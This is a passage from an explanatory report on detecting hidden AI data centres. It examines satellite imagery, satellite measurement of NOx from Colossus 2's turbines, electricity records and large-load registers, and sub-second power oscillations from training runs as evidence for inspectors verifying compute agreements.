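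Epoch AI mostly does not scan the US for unknown data centres, despite the title of 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. It first heard about Amazon's data centres in Mississippi from the New York Times. Knowing that some were in Madison County, its researchers searched satellite images of the area and found a large patch of newly cleared land. They confirmed the discovery by comparing the buildings with those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

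They do sometimes find a data centre by chance. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites they had not known about. This shows that a trained analyst can spot a data centre without being told where it is, at least in a small area where data centres are already common.

In August 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites. Epoch AI estimates that its coverage has grown from 15% of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2025 to 46%. The 90% interval around the 46% figure is wide, partly because nobody knows the world total, which Epoch AI estimates from chip sales.

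The catalogue favours large sites, American sites and those that opened in 2024 or later, and it was not meant to be complete, so the 46% is not the chance that satellite images reveal a given data centre. Epoch AI says that many sites under 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing capacity. The example training run would fit into one such site.

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, reaches a similar conclusion about what photographs are useful for. The federation is an American research group best known for its work on nuclear weapons. The study's author had helped label images for Epoch AI, so the study is not a fully independent test of the method.

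One of its two case studies follows the construction of a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On 21 April 2025 the developer, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows that builders had not finished the foundations, and the visible steelwork was still nearing completion in August. Khazna had promised in October 2024 that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. By the following April it was giving December 2026 as the date for the first phase. In this case, cheap or free images were a better guide to progress than the company's statements.

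The other case is Colossus, an AI data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's cooling method gave 200 to 500 MW, against a published capacity of about 300 MW. The study found the three substations easy to identify, and correctly inferred the capacity of one from its resemblance to another. An aerial photograph from April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, though the company had permits for 15. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and an image from October showed 12.

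The Federation of American Scientists concludes that ordinary satellite images are better for tracking construction than for finding unknown sites. Construction changes a large area over many months, whereas a finished data centre may look like any other big building, and the substation next to it may serve another customer. The best time for an inspector to find a new site is therefore before it opens. Smaller data centres can also occupy existing buildings, which would not go through this construction stage.

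### Can software do the looking?

No team of analysts could examine every large building in a country, so a search would need software to produce a shortlist. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a classifier for this purpose in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

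The result is encouraging for sites the size of the example run, but how much a perfect score shows depends on the number of sites above 10 MW, which Koopmanschap and Barten do not give. If there were only ten, a classifier that misses a quarter of such sites in general would still have a one in twenty chance of catching all ten. With a hundred, a classifier with the same chance of catching them all would miss only about 3% in general.

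Koopmanschap and Barten also give no false-alarm rate, which matters at least as much for a search. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of large ordinary buildings, a country with 100,000 of them would have about 1,000 false candidates, which analysts could check by eye. At 10% there would be 10,000, and it would make more sense to start with other evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten also caution that their figure for the smallest reliably detectable site rests on this single analysis.

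### The exhaust from Colossus 2

Some AI developers now generate their own electricity because the grid cannot supply enough soon enough. Burning gas at high temperature makes nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine into nitric oxide (NO) and nitrogen dioxide (NO₂), together called NOx. Nitrogen dioxide absorbs blue and ultraviolet light, so a satellite can measure it in sunlight reflected by the Earth.

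*Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) used this to measure the emissions of a gas power plant that serves Colossus 2, an AI data centre in Memphis. The plant is about 1.5 kilometres from the data centre, across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. By July 2026, Colossus 2 had about 770,000 chips and needed nearly 1 gigawatt for computing.

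SpaceXAI began running temporary turbines on trailers there in late 2025, and by August 2026 it had 69. In March 2026 it received a permit for 41 permanent turbines with catalytic equipment that removes most of the nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. Construction fell behind, so the temporary turbines kept running. In late July only 14 of them had the catalytic equipment.

The team used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that stays above the same part of the Earth and measures the air over the contiguous United States every hour. Its pixels are 2 by 4.5 kilometres, too large to show the plant itself. They first compared April to July 2025, before the plant opened, with the same months of 2026. The average amount of nitrogen dioxide within 10 kilometres of the plant rose by half, and the highest readings moved from the city of Memphis to just downwind of it.

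Lighter winds can also let pollution build up, but the wind was only about 15% weaker in 2026. An older power plant nearby was another possible source, but its chimney monitors recorded only about 20 kilograms of NOx an hour in both periods. The new turbines were therefore the likely cause.

Calculating an emission rate was harder because a single hourly image is too noisy, and a simple average of many images would smear the plume in a circle around the plant as the wind changed direction. The team therefore rotated each cloud-free image until the wind pointed the same way in all of them, left out hours with little wind, and averaged the rest over two weeks. The plant's plume then builds up along one line, while pollution from roads and other fixed sources is scattered because rotating the images moves those sources to different positions.

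Memphis still produced enough nitrogen dioxide to show up even when scattered. To remove this background, the team made a rotated average in the same way from images taken between December 2024 and June 2025, before the turbines arrived. They scaled this earlier average to match the air upwind of the plant in each later average, then subtracted it. The earlier images serve the same purpose as the "off" observations in a radio search, but they are taken at a different time instead of in a different direction.

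To get from the remaining plume to an emission rate, imagine a line across it at right angles to the wind. The amount of gas that crosses the line each second is

wind speed × excess gas added up along the line.

The team multiplied this by 1.38 to include nitric oxide, which the instrument does not measure. They repeated the calculation at different distances and averaged the highest fifth of the results. The lower results are probably underestimates, because close to the plant much of the nitric oxide has not yet turned into nitrogen dioxide, and far away chemical reactions have removed part of both.

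They tested the satellite method on seven American power plants whose chimneys have continuous monitors. True emissions averaged 1.78 times the satellite estimate, ranging from 1.44 to 1.89 times across the plants. For Colossus 2, the uncorrected estimate from March 2026 onwards was 489 kilograms an hour, and multiplying by 1.78 gives 870.

This calibration is the best part of the study, because without it the answer would have been too low by almost half. The seven plants stand far from any city, so the team could use the air upwind of each one as the background. Southaven is next to Memphis, where the team removed the background in a different way, so the correction is valid there only if the method still errs by about the same factor.

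The team first detected a plume in December 2025, at 530 ± 220 kilograms an hour. Emissions averaged 870 ± 165 kilograms an hour after February and peaked at around 1,250 in August. The permitted turbines, with their catalytic equipment, should emit about 47 kilograms an hour. The measured average was about 19 times that, with a 95% interval of 11 to 26. Even an 11-fold difference is far too large for errors in the method to explain.

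### What a clean plant would hide

Gauld and colleagues also report that their analysis could not have detected emissions at the permitted level of 47 kilograms an hour, because two-week estimates for the calibration plants were typically off by 213 kilograms an hour. If SpaceXAI had run only the 41 permitted turbines, within their limits, this method would not have detected the power plant of the largest operating data centre in the United States.

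A site the size of the example training run would be invisible even with dirty turbines. The team calculated that the turbines without catalytic equipment emitted about 0.93 grams for each kilowatt-hour they could have produced. For a site that draws 40 MW, this comes to

40,000 kW × 0.93 g/kWh = 37 kg an hour.

Some of the turbines were probably idle part of the time, so actual emissions per kilowatt-hour would be higher. But even at three times the rate, the site would emit about 110 kilograms an hour, half the typical error of a two-week estimate.

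The amount of gas is also a poor measure of electricity. Catalytic equipment can cut a turbine's emissions of the gas to a small fraction without changing its power output, so an inspector needs to know which turbines have it before estimating power from emissions. The plume looks the same whether the turbines power AI chips or a town, and the team could connect it to computing only because public records already identified the plant's customer. If a data centre uses grid electricity, the gas comes from power stations that may be hundreds of kilometres away, and it is mixed with emissions from supplying other customers.

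The method works well for monitoring a large gas plant at a known location. It independently showed when the turbines started and how their emissions grew, and photographs could also show the number and type of turbines. It would be slower outside North America because most satellites that measure nitrogen dioxide worldwide pass over a place once a day, so they would need months to collect as many images as TEMPO does in two weeks.

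### Nitrogen dioxide on other planets

Astronomers have proposed looking for the same gas, nitrogen dioxide, as a technosignature. In *Nitrogen Dioxide Pollution as a Signature of Extraterrestrial Technology*, Kopparapu, Arney and colleagues (2021) modelled an Earth-like planet with the Earth's present level of the gas, orbiting a Sun-like star 33 light-years away. They calculated that a space telescope with a 15-metre mirror would need about 400 hours to detect it, assuming no clouds. That is about the observing time of the Hubble Ultra Deep Field.

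The telescope would see the whole planet as a single point, so the emissions would have to be enormous. Human activity releases nitrogen oxides containing about 32 million tonnes of nitrogen a year. The Southaven plant's 870 kilograms an hour is less than 0.01 per cent of that.

An astronomer looking for nitrogen dioxide on another planet would also face different confounders. On Earth, soil bacteria and lightning produce about a third as much of these gases as people do, so the astronomer would have to show that the planet's natural sources could not produce the amount detected. Clouds and fine airborne particles can also look like the gas because they absorb light at the same wavelengths. Gauld's team could rule out many such alternatives with images from before the plant opened and measurements from chimneys, neither of which exists for another planet.

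Both searches have to correct for chemistry. Less of a cooler star's light can break up nitrogen dioxide, and Kopparapu and colleagues calculate that the same emissions would leave nearly twice as much of the gas in a planet's atmosphere if its star were somewhat smaller than the Sun. An astronomer would therefore need to know the star well to estimate the planet's industrial emissions, just as Gauld's team needed a correction from plants with known emissions.

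If astronomers found no nitrogen dioxide, they could set an upper limit on how much the planet has. *Disruption of a Planetary Nitrogen Cycle as Evidence of Extraterrestrial Agriculture* (2022) objects to relying on the gas because a long-lived civilisation may have stopped burning fuel, which runs out and causes harmful pollution. Kopparapu and colleagues accept that the sign may be short-lived, but point out that the same could be true of radio signals. The gas can also decline without technology declining. In the United States, nitrogen dioxide levels fell by a factor of three between 1980 and 2019, while electricity generation grew by about 80%.

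## Can electricity records expose an undeclared data centre?

Most data centres buy their electricity from the grid, so they have no large gas plant of their own to observe. But grid connections and electricity bills leave records, and billing meters are usually accurate to within 1%, which is far better than an estimate based on counting cooling fans. The main difficulties are obtaining the records and working out what the electricity is used for.

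### Who can see what

A utility, the company that delivers electricity, learns about a large site before it opens. A customer who wants 40 MW has to request it in advance, because the utility may need to build a line or a substation first. The request includes a location, a date and an amount of power. Once the site is running, a billing meter records its electricity use, usually every 15 to 60 minutes for large customers.

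A grid operator balances supply and demand across a region and measures the power flowing through major substations every few seconds. A large data centre often has a substation to itself, in which case the measured flow is the data centre's load. If it shares a substation with a town, the operator can see the total rise by, for example, 40 MW, but not which customer caused the increase.

A foreign government normally sees only published totals. Wasil and colleagues suggest it could learn more by obtaining grid data through espionage or by using devices that measure grid activity. An agreement could also give inspectors a right to the records.

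| Record | Who holds it | What it shows | Access an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection request | Utility, often the grid operator too | Applicant, place, date and planned power | The utility's files, or public filings where they exist |
| Billing meter | Utility | One customer's use, every 15 to 60 minutes | The utility's cooperation |
| Substation flow | Grid operator | Total power to everyone the substation serves | Control-room data, or separate sensors |
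| National total | Statistics office | A whole country's use by month or year | None, if the country publishes it |

A government that wants to hide a data centre can probably also make its utility falsify its records. Inspectors with access to both customer meters and substation flows could check one against the other. Suppose the customers behind one substation use 60 MW according to their meters, and the wires lose another 3 MW. If 103 MW is flowing in, the remaining 40 MW is going to unrecorded users.

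### Registers of large loads

The US government does not know how much electricity data centres use. In November 2026, its energy statistics agency, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), proposed an annual survey of every data centre designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the agency expects about 1,400 replies and acknowledges that no existing source measures this consumption comprehensively. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates national consumption from equipment shipments and models of how much power each device uses.

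EIA started with pilot studies in three regions, where it identified 196 companies that run data centres (EIA, 2026). Senator Warren's office (2026) objected that taking part was voluntary and that a company had to report on only one of its sites.

The operator of a hidden site would not fill in the form, and EIA would publish only aggregate figures anyway. But an inspector with lists of both declared data centres and large electricity customers could compare them, then visit the customers that have not declared a data centre and whose business does not explain their consumption.

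Grid operators want such customer lists for a different reason: very large computing loads can destabilise the grid. In July 2026 PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 states, proposed a data-centre registry (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). Federal regulators rejected most of PJM's plan for connecting large loads that October (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). According to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026, *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管*), they have since approved a rule requiring utilities to report customers of 50 MW or more to a large-load register.

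NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, also submitted a proposal to the regulators in November, according to Patel (2026) in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*. Its threshold would also be 50 MW, and it would apply to computing sites that receive power at 100 kilovolts or more.

The example training run would draw 30 to 45 MW, which is below both thresholds. An agreement could build on these registers but would have to lower the threshold, perhaps to 10 MW.

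Connection requests appear earlier than any register entry but are a poor guide to what will be built. *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that the Texas grid operator was tracking requests for 226 gigawatts (GW) by December 2025, up from 63 GW in 2024, and that about 73% of the requests were for data centres. The 226 GW total is half the average demand of the United States in 2023. Developers often apply in several places for one project, so much of this capacity will probably never be built. An inspector who followed up every request would spend most of the time on sites where nothing had been built.

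### Do AI sites run flat?

Koopmanschap and Barten describe the signature to look for in utility records as a high, continuous load that hardly changes between day and night. Engineers measure steadiness with the load factor:

load factor = average power / peak power.

A site that peaks at 40 MW and averages 36 MW has a load factor of 90%.

Training fits this description well in theory. *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) uses load factors of 98.7% for training and 92.3% for inference, the work of answering users' requests. But a software tool generated these load curves, so they reflect what modellers expect and are not measurements. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review, also describes training as similar to a steady industrial load from hour to hour, while inference follows users' daily and weekly habits. (Training power swings a good deal from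 second to second, but a billing meter averages that away.)

Real data centres seem to be less steady. *Powering the Future of AI* (2026) uses half-hourly records from 87 British data centres between 2023 and July 2025, which had load factors above 67%. It also uses records from very large sites in Texas, where the load factor was above 52% and demand varied more with the time of day and the season. Neither set isolates AI training, and there seems to be no public meter record of a site used only for training.

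A load that is steady from hour to hour can also have a low load factor over a year. If an operator fills a new site gradually, so that its power rises in a straight line from 10 to 40 MW over the year, the average is 25 MW and the load factor is only 62.5%, even if power barely changes within any one day. Cooling adds a seasonal swing because it uses more electricity in summer. A monitor should therefore calculate the load factor separately for each day or week.

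How much a data centre's power use varies over the day depends on how busy its chips are. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) simulated a 10 MW site running a mix of training and fine-tuning jobs, based on job records from a Shanghai AI Lab data centre. At an average utilisation of 40% or 60%, power use had a visible daily cycle, because people submit more jobs at some hours than at others. At 80%, there was always a queue of jobs waiting, which kept the site close to full power.

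A single long training run that occupies a whole site should therefore produce a very flat load, while a site where researchers run many small experiments may not. A monitor that kept only the flattest loads could miss the experiments that a secret project needs before its final run. Accepting everything above 50% would include many of the real data centres, but also many ordinary factories.

### Other loads that never stop

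Koopmanschap and Barten list the other customers with this signature. At 10 MW, they include smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, and large hospital and university campuses. At 1 MW, they also include hotels, supermarkets, cold stores and telephone exchanges. At 100 kW, the United States alone has millions of businesses of similar size. The table gives rough sizes and some ways to tell them apart.

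| Site | Typical power | What distinguishes it from a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency mine | Up to 500 MW | May switch off when electricity is expensive |
| Aluminium smelter | Hundreds of MW | Deliveries of alumina, shipments of metal |
| Chip factory | Tens of MW to over 100 | Large staff, ultrapure water, special gases |
| Paper mill | Tens of MW | Wood or waste paper, steam, often its own generators |
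| Chemical plant | Tens of MW or more | Tanks, pipework and tanker traffic |
| Hospital campus | A few MW, sometimes 10 | Higher use by day, patients and visitors |
| Cold store | Up to a few MW | Higher use in summer, refrigerated lorries |
| Telephone exchange | Usually under 1 MW | Listed as part of a telecoms network |

A utility has each customer's name and line of business as well as the size of its load, so an inspector can check whether the consumption makes sense for that business. An aluminium smelter needs about 14 megawatt-hours for each tonne of metal, so a steady 40 MW should produce around 25,000 tonnes a year, or nearly 70 tonnes a day. If no metal leaves the site, the customer's claim to be smelting aluminium is false. The same check works for paper and chlorine, but less well for a university, which may have legitimate reasons to run computers.

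Cryptocurrency mines are the hardest to rule out because they are also data centres, with similar buildings and no physical product. In Rockdale, Texas, two mines that could each need up to 500 MW stand on the site of a former aluminium smelter. Steady demand recorded there would be consistent with aluminium smelting, bitcoin mining or AI.

The best-known count of American cryptocurrency mines is EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024). EIA identified 137 sites but could estimate maximum power for only 101 of them, totalling 10,275 MW. Those 101 sites average about 100 MW each, more than twice the power of the example run. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute the 10,275 MW to all 137 sites, so their total is probably too low.

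EIA compiled its list of cryptocurrency mines from trade publications, company accounts, news reports, internet searches and miners' replies to letters from members of Congress. It did not find the mines by looking for steady loads, and it notes that they are hard to identify among millions of electricity customers. The local utilities must have known about every 100 MW customer they served, but a national agency without their records had to rely on news and other public sources, much as Epoch AI does to find AI data centres.

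No newer count seems to exist. The Congressional Research Service still used the figure 137 in April 2026. EIA began a mandatory survey of miners in early 2024, but withdrew it on 1 March that year after mining companies sued.

Electricity prices can help distinguish cryptocurrency mines from AI sites. Power is a mine's main operating cost, so many mines shut down when it becomes expensive, and some are paid for agreeing to do so. A Texas programme with mines among its major participants had enlisted up to 1,530 MW of demand that could switch off at peak times. An AI developer has much more money tied up in chips and loses valuable time if they stand idle. An inspector could therefore look for a supposed mine that keeps running through price spikes. This would only be a hint, because a mine with a fixed-price contract may have no reason to stop, and some AI operators may agree to reduce their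 load in exchange for a faster connection.

### Electricity use and the size of the economy

An outside government might be able to use national electricity totals instead of the utility's records. As a precedent, Wasil and colleagues point to economists who compared China's reported economic growth with its energy consumption and suggested from the mismatch that the growth figures were exaggerated. A country with a hidden data centre would show the opposite mismatch, using more electricity than its known economy should need.

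The numbers make this hopeless for a single site. A data centre that draws 100 MW all year uses

100 MW × 8,760 hours = 876,000 MWh, or about 0.88 TWh.

In a country that uses 10,000 TWh a year, roughly as much as China, that is 0.009% of the total. The example training run, which uses 0.07 to 0.11 TWh over its 100 days, would account for about 0.001%.

To notice the 100 MW site, an analyst would have to predict the country's electricity use to better than one part in 10,000. A leap day alone adds about 27 TWh, as much as 31 such sites use in a year. An extra aluminium smelter producing half a million tonnes a year uses 7 TWh, as much as eight sites, and adds little to the economy relative to the power it uses. The economists who doubted China's growth were looking for discrepancies of whole percentage points, and 1% of 10,000 TWh is 100 TWh, or 114 sites of 100 MW.

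Nobody seems to have measured how accurately economic data can predict electricity use for this purpose, but the required accuracy is easy to state. If the prediction has a relative error e and the country uses E in a year, the hidden load that would just match the error is

P = e × E / 8,760 hours.

With an error of 1%, P is 11.4 GW. With an error of 0.1%, which would be remarkably good, P is still 1.1 GW, or about 25 to 38 of the example sites running at once. The method could set a very loose upper limit on a country's total hidden computing, but only if the government that might be hiding the sites publishes honest totals.

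Estimates of a single industry's electricity use have errors much larger than 1%. The EIA estimated that American bitcoin mines used between 25 and 91 TWh in 2023, and the gap between those figures is 75 times what one 100 MW site would use in a year. A later US Department of Energy study, summarised by the Congressional Research Service, estimated between 25 and 100 TWh for 2024. These mines were not particularly secretive, and some belonged to companies that published accounts.

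Whole industries do show up in the electricity totals of smaller areas. Data centres' share of Oregon's electricity use rose from about 3% to about 23% in a decade, according to Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use* (2026), and they account for 96% of the growth in the state's power sales since 2020. An outsider who knew nothing about them could have seen from the sales figures that there was large new demand for electricity.

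The smaller the area, the better the comparison works. A 40 MW site would be 0.0035% of the average load in a country that uses 10,000 TWh a year, 0.4% in a region that averages 10 GW, and 40% at a substation that averages 100 MW. An inspector could notice it at the substation without an economic model. But countries rarely publish figures for individual substations, so using the method at that level again depends on access to the grid operator's data.

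### Sites that generate their own electricity

Many industrial sites generate some or all of their own power. If a generator is on the same side of the utility's meter as the machines it supplies, the grid's records show only what the site buys, which may be nothing. A 2025 draft report by New York State, cited in the Congressional Research Service's study, covered 11 mining operators that needed about 7.7 TWh. On-site generation supplied 1.6 TWh of that, so even perfect grid records would have missed about a fifth of their consumption.

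On-site generation is also becoming less suspicious. A bill in the US Congress, the PRICE Act, would require data centres above about 50 MW to have enough generation on site to cover all their needs. If such rules spread, a large power user without a large grid connection will look normal to an inspector.

However, a site that burns fuel needs that fuel delivered. A 40 MW site whose generators turn 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity burns 100 MW of fuel. That is about 240,000 cubic metres of natural gas a day, which needs a substantial pipeline connection that the gas company will meter. Running on diesel would take about 240,000 litres a day, or seven large tanker lorries. To detect the gas use, inspectors would need the gas supplier's cooperation instead of the electricity supplier's, but they could see the diesel lorries from above.

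The generators also release 60 MW of their fuel energy as heat, on top of the 40 MW from the computers, so the site gives off two and a half times as much heat as one that buys its power. Turbine exhaust is hundreds of degrees hotter than a data centre's coolers, so a thermal satellite can pick out its outlets more easily. But a plant of this size emits too little nitrogen dioxide for current satellite methods to detect. Solar panels need no fuel, but they would have to cover around 4 square kilometres to average 40 MW, and the site would need very large batteries for the night.

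Fuel deliveries and exhaust can't reveal a data centre that draws its power from an existing power station. EIA describes a cryptocurrency mine in Pennsylvania that takes its electricity directly from the nuclear plant next door. The best evidence then is the power station's own records, which would show that it generates more than it sends to the grid. In the United States, nearly every power plant reports its output to EIA. At five small plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania, EIA found that generation rose sharply from 2021, when miners moved in, and that the plants used a growing share of it on site. EIA knew which plants to examine from press articles and company reports, but the change is large enough that a systematic search of the same data might have found it.

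State air permits for generators are another possible source. EIA began compiling an inventory of them under an emergency approval in February 2026, and it asks to continue the work in its *Agency Information Collection Proposed Extension*. A generator with a permit at an address with no known factory or hospital would be worth a closer look.

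## Does training leave a recognisable pattern in power use?

A billing meter can show that a site draws 40 MW around the clock, as many factories do, but not what the power is used for. Readings taken several times a second can show more, because thousands of chips compute and pause in unison while a large model trains, making the whole site's power draw rise and fall. At least one utility has recorded such a cycle at a data centre for a year. Its usefulness to an inspector depends on how close the sensor is and what else nearby produces a similar pattern.

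### Why the chips pause together

In each round of training, called an iteration, the chips must exchange results before starting on the next batch of data, and they all have to wait for the slowest to finish. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports that a chip draws close to its rated power while computing and can fall almost to its idle power during the exchange. The same drop happens when the run saves a checkpoint, a copy of its progress that prevents a fault from wasting weeks of work.

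Their readings come from a production job on racks of H100s. Most of the variation in power lay between 0.2 and 3 hertz (Hz), or from one cycle every five seconds to three cycles a second. Other jobs may pause only once every few tens of seconds, depending on their size. The power swings grow in proportion to the number of chips. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models, an early public account of the problem, described swings of tens of megawatts, and Choukse and colleagues now describe swings of hundreds of megawatts.

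Inference is less synchronised than training because each group of servers handles its own users' requests, so peaks in some groups are partly offset by lulls in others. The combined fluctuation of N independent machines grows only as √N, so 10,000 of them swing about 100 times as much as one machine, compared with 10,000 times if they moved in step. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* cites a study of cloud data centres with results consistent with this pattern. Training peaked within about 3% of the maximum power available, while inference stayed about 21% below it.

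### A year of readings from one data centre

The best field record comes from Dominion Energy, a utility in Virginia. In July 2025 one of its transmission lines went out of service, and the power on a neighbouring line began to swing by 10 to 15 MW every 2.5 seconds, sometimes setting off an overload alarm. Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, found that a 100 MW data centre had been following the same cycle before the outage, so the outage had not made the grid unstable, as it had seemed to. It had sent all of the data centre's power down one line, where the swing was easier to notice. The team traced the swing to one of the data centre's two supply connections by comparing its strength and timing at different points.

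They then went through about a year of readings, starting from the month the connection opened. In the summer of 2024 the main cycle lasted about 1.4 seconds. The most common cycle over the whole period lasted five seconds, and the 2.5-second cycle appeared only after nearly a year. Each pattern continued for at least several days before another replaced it.

The first paper does not say what the data centre was computing. *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* (Mishra, Delaree and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same utility, calls the site an AI training load but does not explain how Dominion knows. The two papers are good evidence that a training site can have a strong cycle in its power use that a utility's sensors detect, but they do not test whether an analyst could recognise training from the cycle alone.

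The later paper does offer a tool that a monitor could use. The software computes the mix of frequencies in each minute of data, compresses this to a few numbers, and detects when those numbers shift. In a three-hour sample from the site, it marked the start and end of all five bursts of faster activity and raised no false alarms in the quiet stretches. An inspector could use it to tell when a site changes what it is doing, but not what the new activity is.

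Other recordings differ again. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) analyses five recordings made at the chips rather than at a site's meter. The training jobs had a cycle of 10 to 13 seconds, and the inference jobs also had a cycle, of 0.75 seconds. The paper warns that other models and hardware would give different results. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) adds more public recordings, but it too notes that open data are limited. On present evidence, training has a cycle but no characteristic period that an inspector could look up in advance.

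### How often a meter must take readings

A meter needs more than two readings per cycle to follow a cycle, so a five-second cycle needs readings more often than every 2.5 seconds. Dominion used phasor measurement units, the fast grid sensors in the table, which record voltage and current with precise time stamps.

| Instrument | Typical time between readings | Shortest cycle it can follow |
|---|---|---|
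| Billing meter | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Control-room measurement | 4 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Fast grid sensor | 1/30 second | 1/15 second |

A billing meter also averages the power between readings, and 15 minutes contain 180 five-second cycles, whose highs and lows cancel. Averaging over a time τ shrinks a swing of frequency f by the factor

|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|.

Averaging over 900 seconds reduces a 0.2 Hz swing to at most 1/565 of its size. A 30 MW swing would therefore appear in the billing data as at most about 0.05 MW, far below the 1 MW error of a meter with 1% accuracy on a 100 MW site.

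Control-room readings can be misleading. If an operator takes a reading every 4 seconds, a 2.5-second cycle looks like a 10-second one, much as a wheel on film can seem to turn slowly. Similarly, Dominion's overload alarm came and went because the control room's readings caught only some of the peaks.

Fast grid sensors can track the main cycle of training. Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues find them highly effective between about 0.1 and 2 Hz in *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (2026), a report from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. At higher frequencies, the sensors' internal filters weaken the measured swing, so a grid operator could underestimate its size. Instruments that record the full electrical waveform avoid this but produce far more data.

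An inspector who can install a meter at the site needs nothing so elaborate. In simulations, Kimpson and colleagues found that two readings a second were enough, provided that each averaged over no more than half a second. (A meter that filters out fast changes before sampling would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover all the frequencies they searched.)

### A 30 MW swing in a 20 GW region

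Most proposals for a wider search would start further from the site, where the swing is a small part of the total. In a region that uses 20 GW, a 30 MW swing is 0.15% of the load. A swing that size implies a site of 100 to 300 MW, given that power falls by about 30% during the exchange phase in the model that Kimpson and colleagues use, and that the swing at Dominion's site was 10% to 15% of its capacity. The example 40 MW training run would swing by 4 to 12 MW, or 0.02% to 0.06% of the region's load.

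Analysts can raise a weak periodic signal above the background by folding, which means cutting the record into pieces one period long and averaging them. The swing falls in the same place in every piece, so it survives. Random changes partly cancel, and after N pieces they shrink from σ to

σ / √N.

Suppose, for illustration, that the region's load varies randomly by 100 MW from one five-second cycle to the next. Folding an hour of data, or 720 cycles, would reduce the random variation to 3.7 MW. Folding a day of data, or 17,280 cycles, would reduce it to about 0.8 MW. A 30 MW swing would be obvious within the hour, and even a 4 MW swing would be five times the noise after a day.

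This assumes that the analyst knows the period almost exactly. Over a day, an error of 0.3 milliseconds in a five-second period makes the last piece slip by a whole cycle relative to the first, and the average washes out. An analyst who does not know the period has to try them all. The number of frequencies to try is roughly the width of the range times the length of the record, so a search from 0.1 to 2 Hz over a day needs

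1.9 Hz × 86,400 s ≈ 164,000 trials.

Each trial is another chance for noise to look like a signal, a problem that radio searches also face with their millions of candidate signals. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 1%, the analyst must limit the rate for each trial to one in 16 million. Large random fluctuations are so rare that a swing needs to be only about twice as big to meet this limit as it would if the period were known.

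An unsteady period makes folding, or averaging successive cycles together, much less effective. In the model behind the simulations, the length of each iteration varies at random by about 10%. These errors add up, so after 25 iterations the timing is typically off by 0.1 × √25 = 0.5 cycles, and peaks fall on top of troughs. Folding therefore works for only about 25 cycles at a time, which reduces the noise fivefold.

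The analyst can still fold many short stretches and add up their signal strengths without aligning their timing, but the smallest detectable swing then shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of stretches. A day contains about 690 stretches, which lowers that limit by roughly another factor of five. In the example, the noise would be about 4 MW instead of 0.8 MW. The 30 MW swing would still be clear, but the example site's 4 to 12 MW swing would be only one to three times the noise, which is too little to rely on when there are so many frequencies to check.

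### Following a cycle that wanders

The average length of an iteration also changes over minutes and hours, because chips overheat, network links become congested, and every chip waits for the slowest. Kimpson and colleagues designed their detector for this. It splits a five-minute record into overlapping 16-second pieces and calculates how strong each frequency is in each piece, compared with the other frequencies. It then looks for a path from piece to piece that stays on strong frequencies without jumping about. Each path gets a score:

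(total strength along the path − total change in frequency) / number of pieces.

Here strength is on a logarithmic scale, and a change of 1/16 Hz subtracts one point from the score. Training produces a high score because the path can follow the cycle as its frequency wanders. Random variation also has a best path, but that path has to keep jumping to reach strong frequencies, so it scores lower.

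The better of two conventional tests detected 98% of simulated runs at a 1% false-alarm rate when the cycle was steady, but only 23% when the cycle typically wandered by 0.4 Hz. The new detector still found every run at that drift, and 96% at 1.5 Hz, the largest drift tested.

The test was fairly favourable to the detector because the meter was at the site, one job had 90% of the computing power, and the cycle lay between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz. Of the three main cycles at Dominion's site, only the 1.4-second one (0.7 Hz) falls in that range. The 2.5-second cycle is within the wider band that the detector searched, but the five-second cycle and the 10-to-13-second cycles are too slow even for that band. The detector could search lower frequencies, but it would need longer pieces of the signal, which give the cycle more time to drift.

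Nobody seems to have tried the method on a region's load, and Dominion's measurements suggest that this would be a poor place for an inspector to start. The full 10 to 15 MW swing was visible on the line that fed the data centre, but at the next large substation it split among several transformers and lines. The nearest power plant, with a capacity of 700 MW, showed no noticeable response. The rhythm may be detectable a short distance upstream, as Parshall reports, but it soon becomes faint. At a substation with an average load of 100 MW, however, the example site's swing would be 4% to 12% of the total. A utility that already has fast sensors at its substations could search each substation's records in turn.

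### Grid disturbances near data centres

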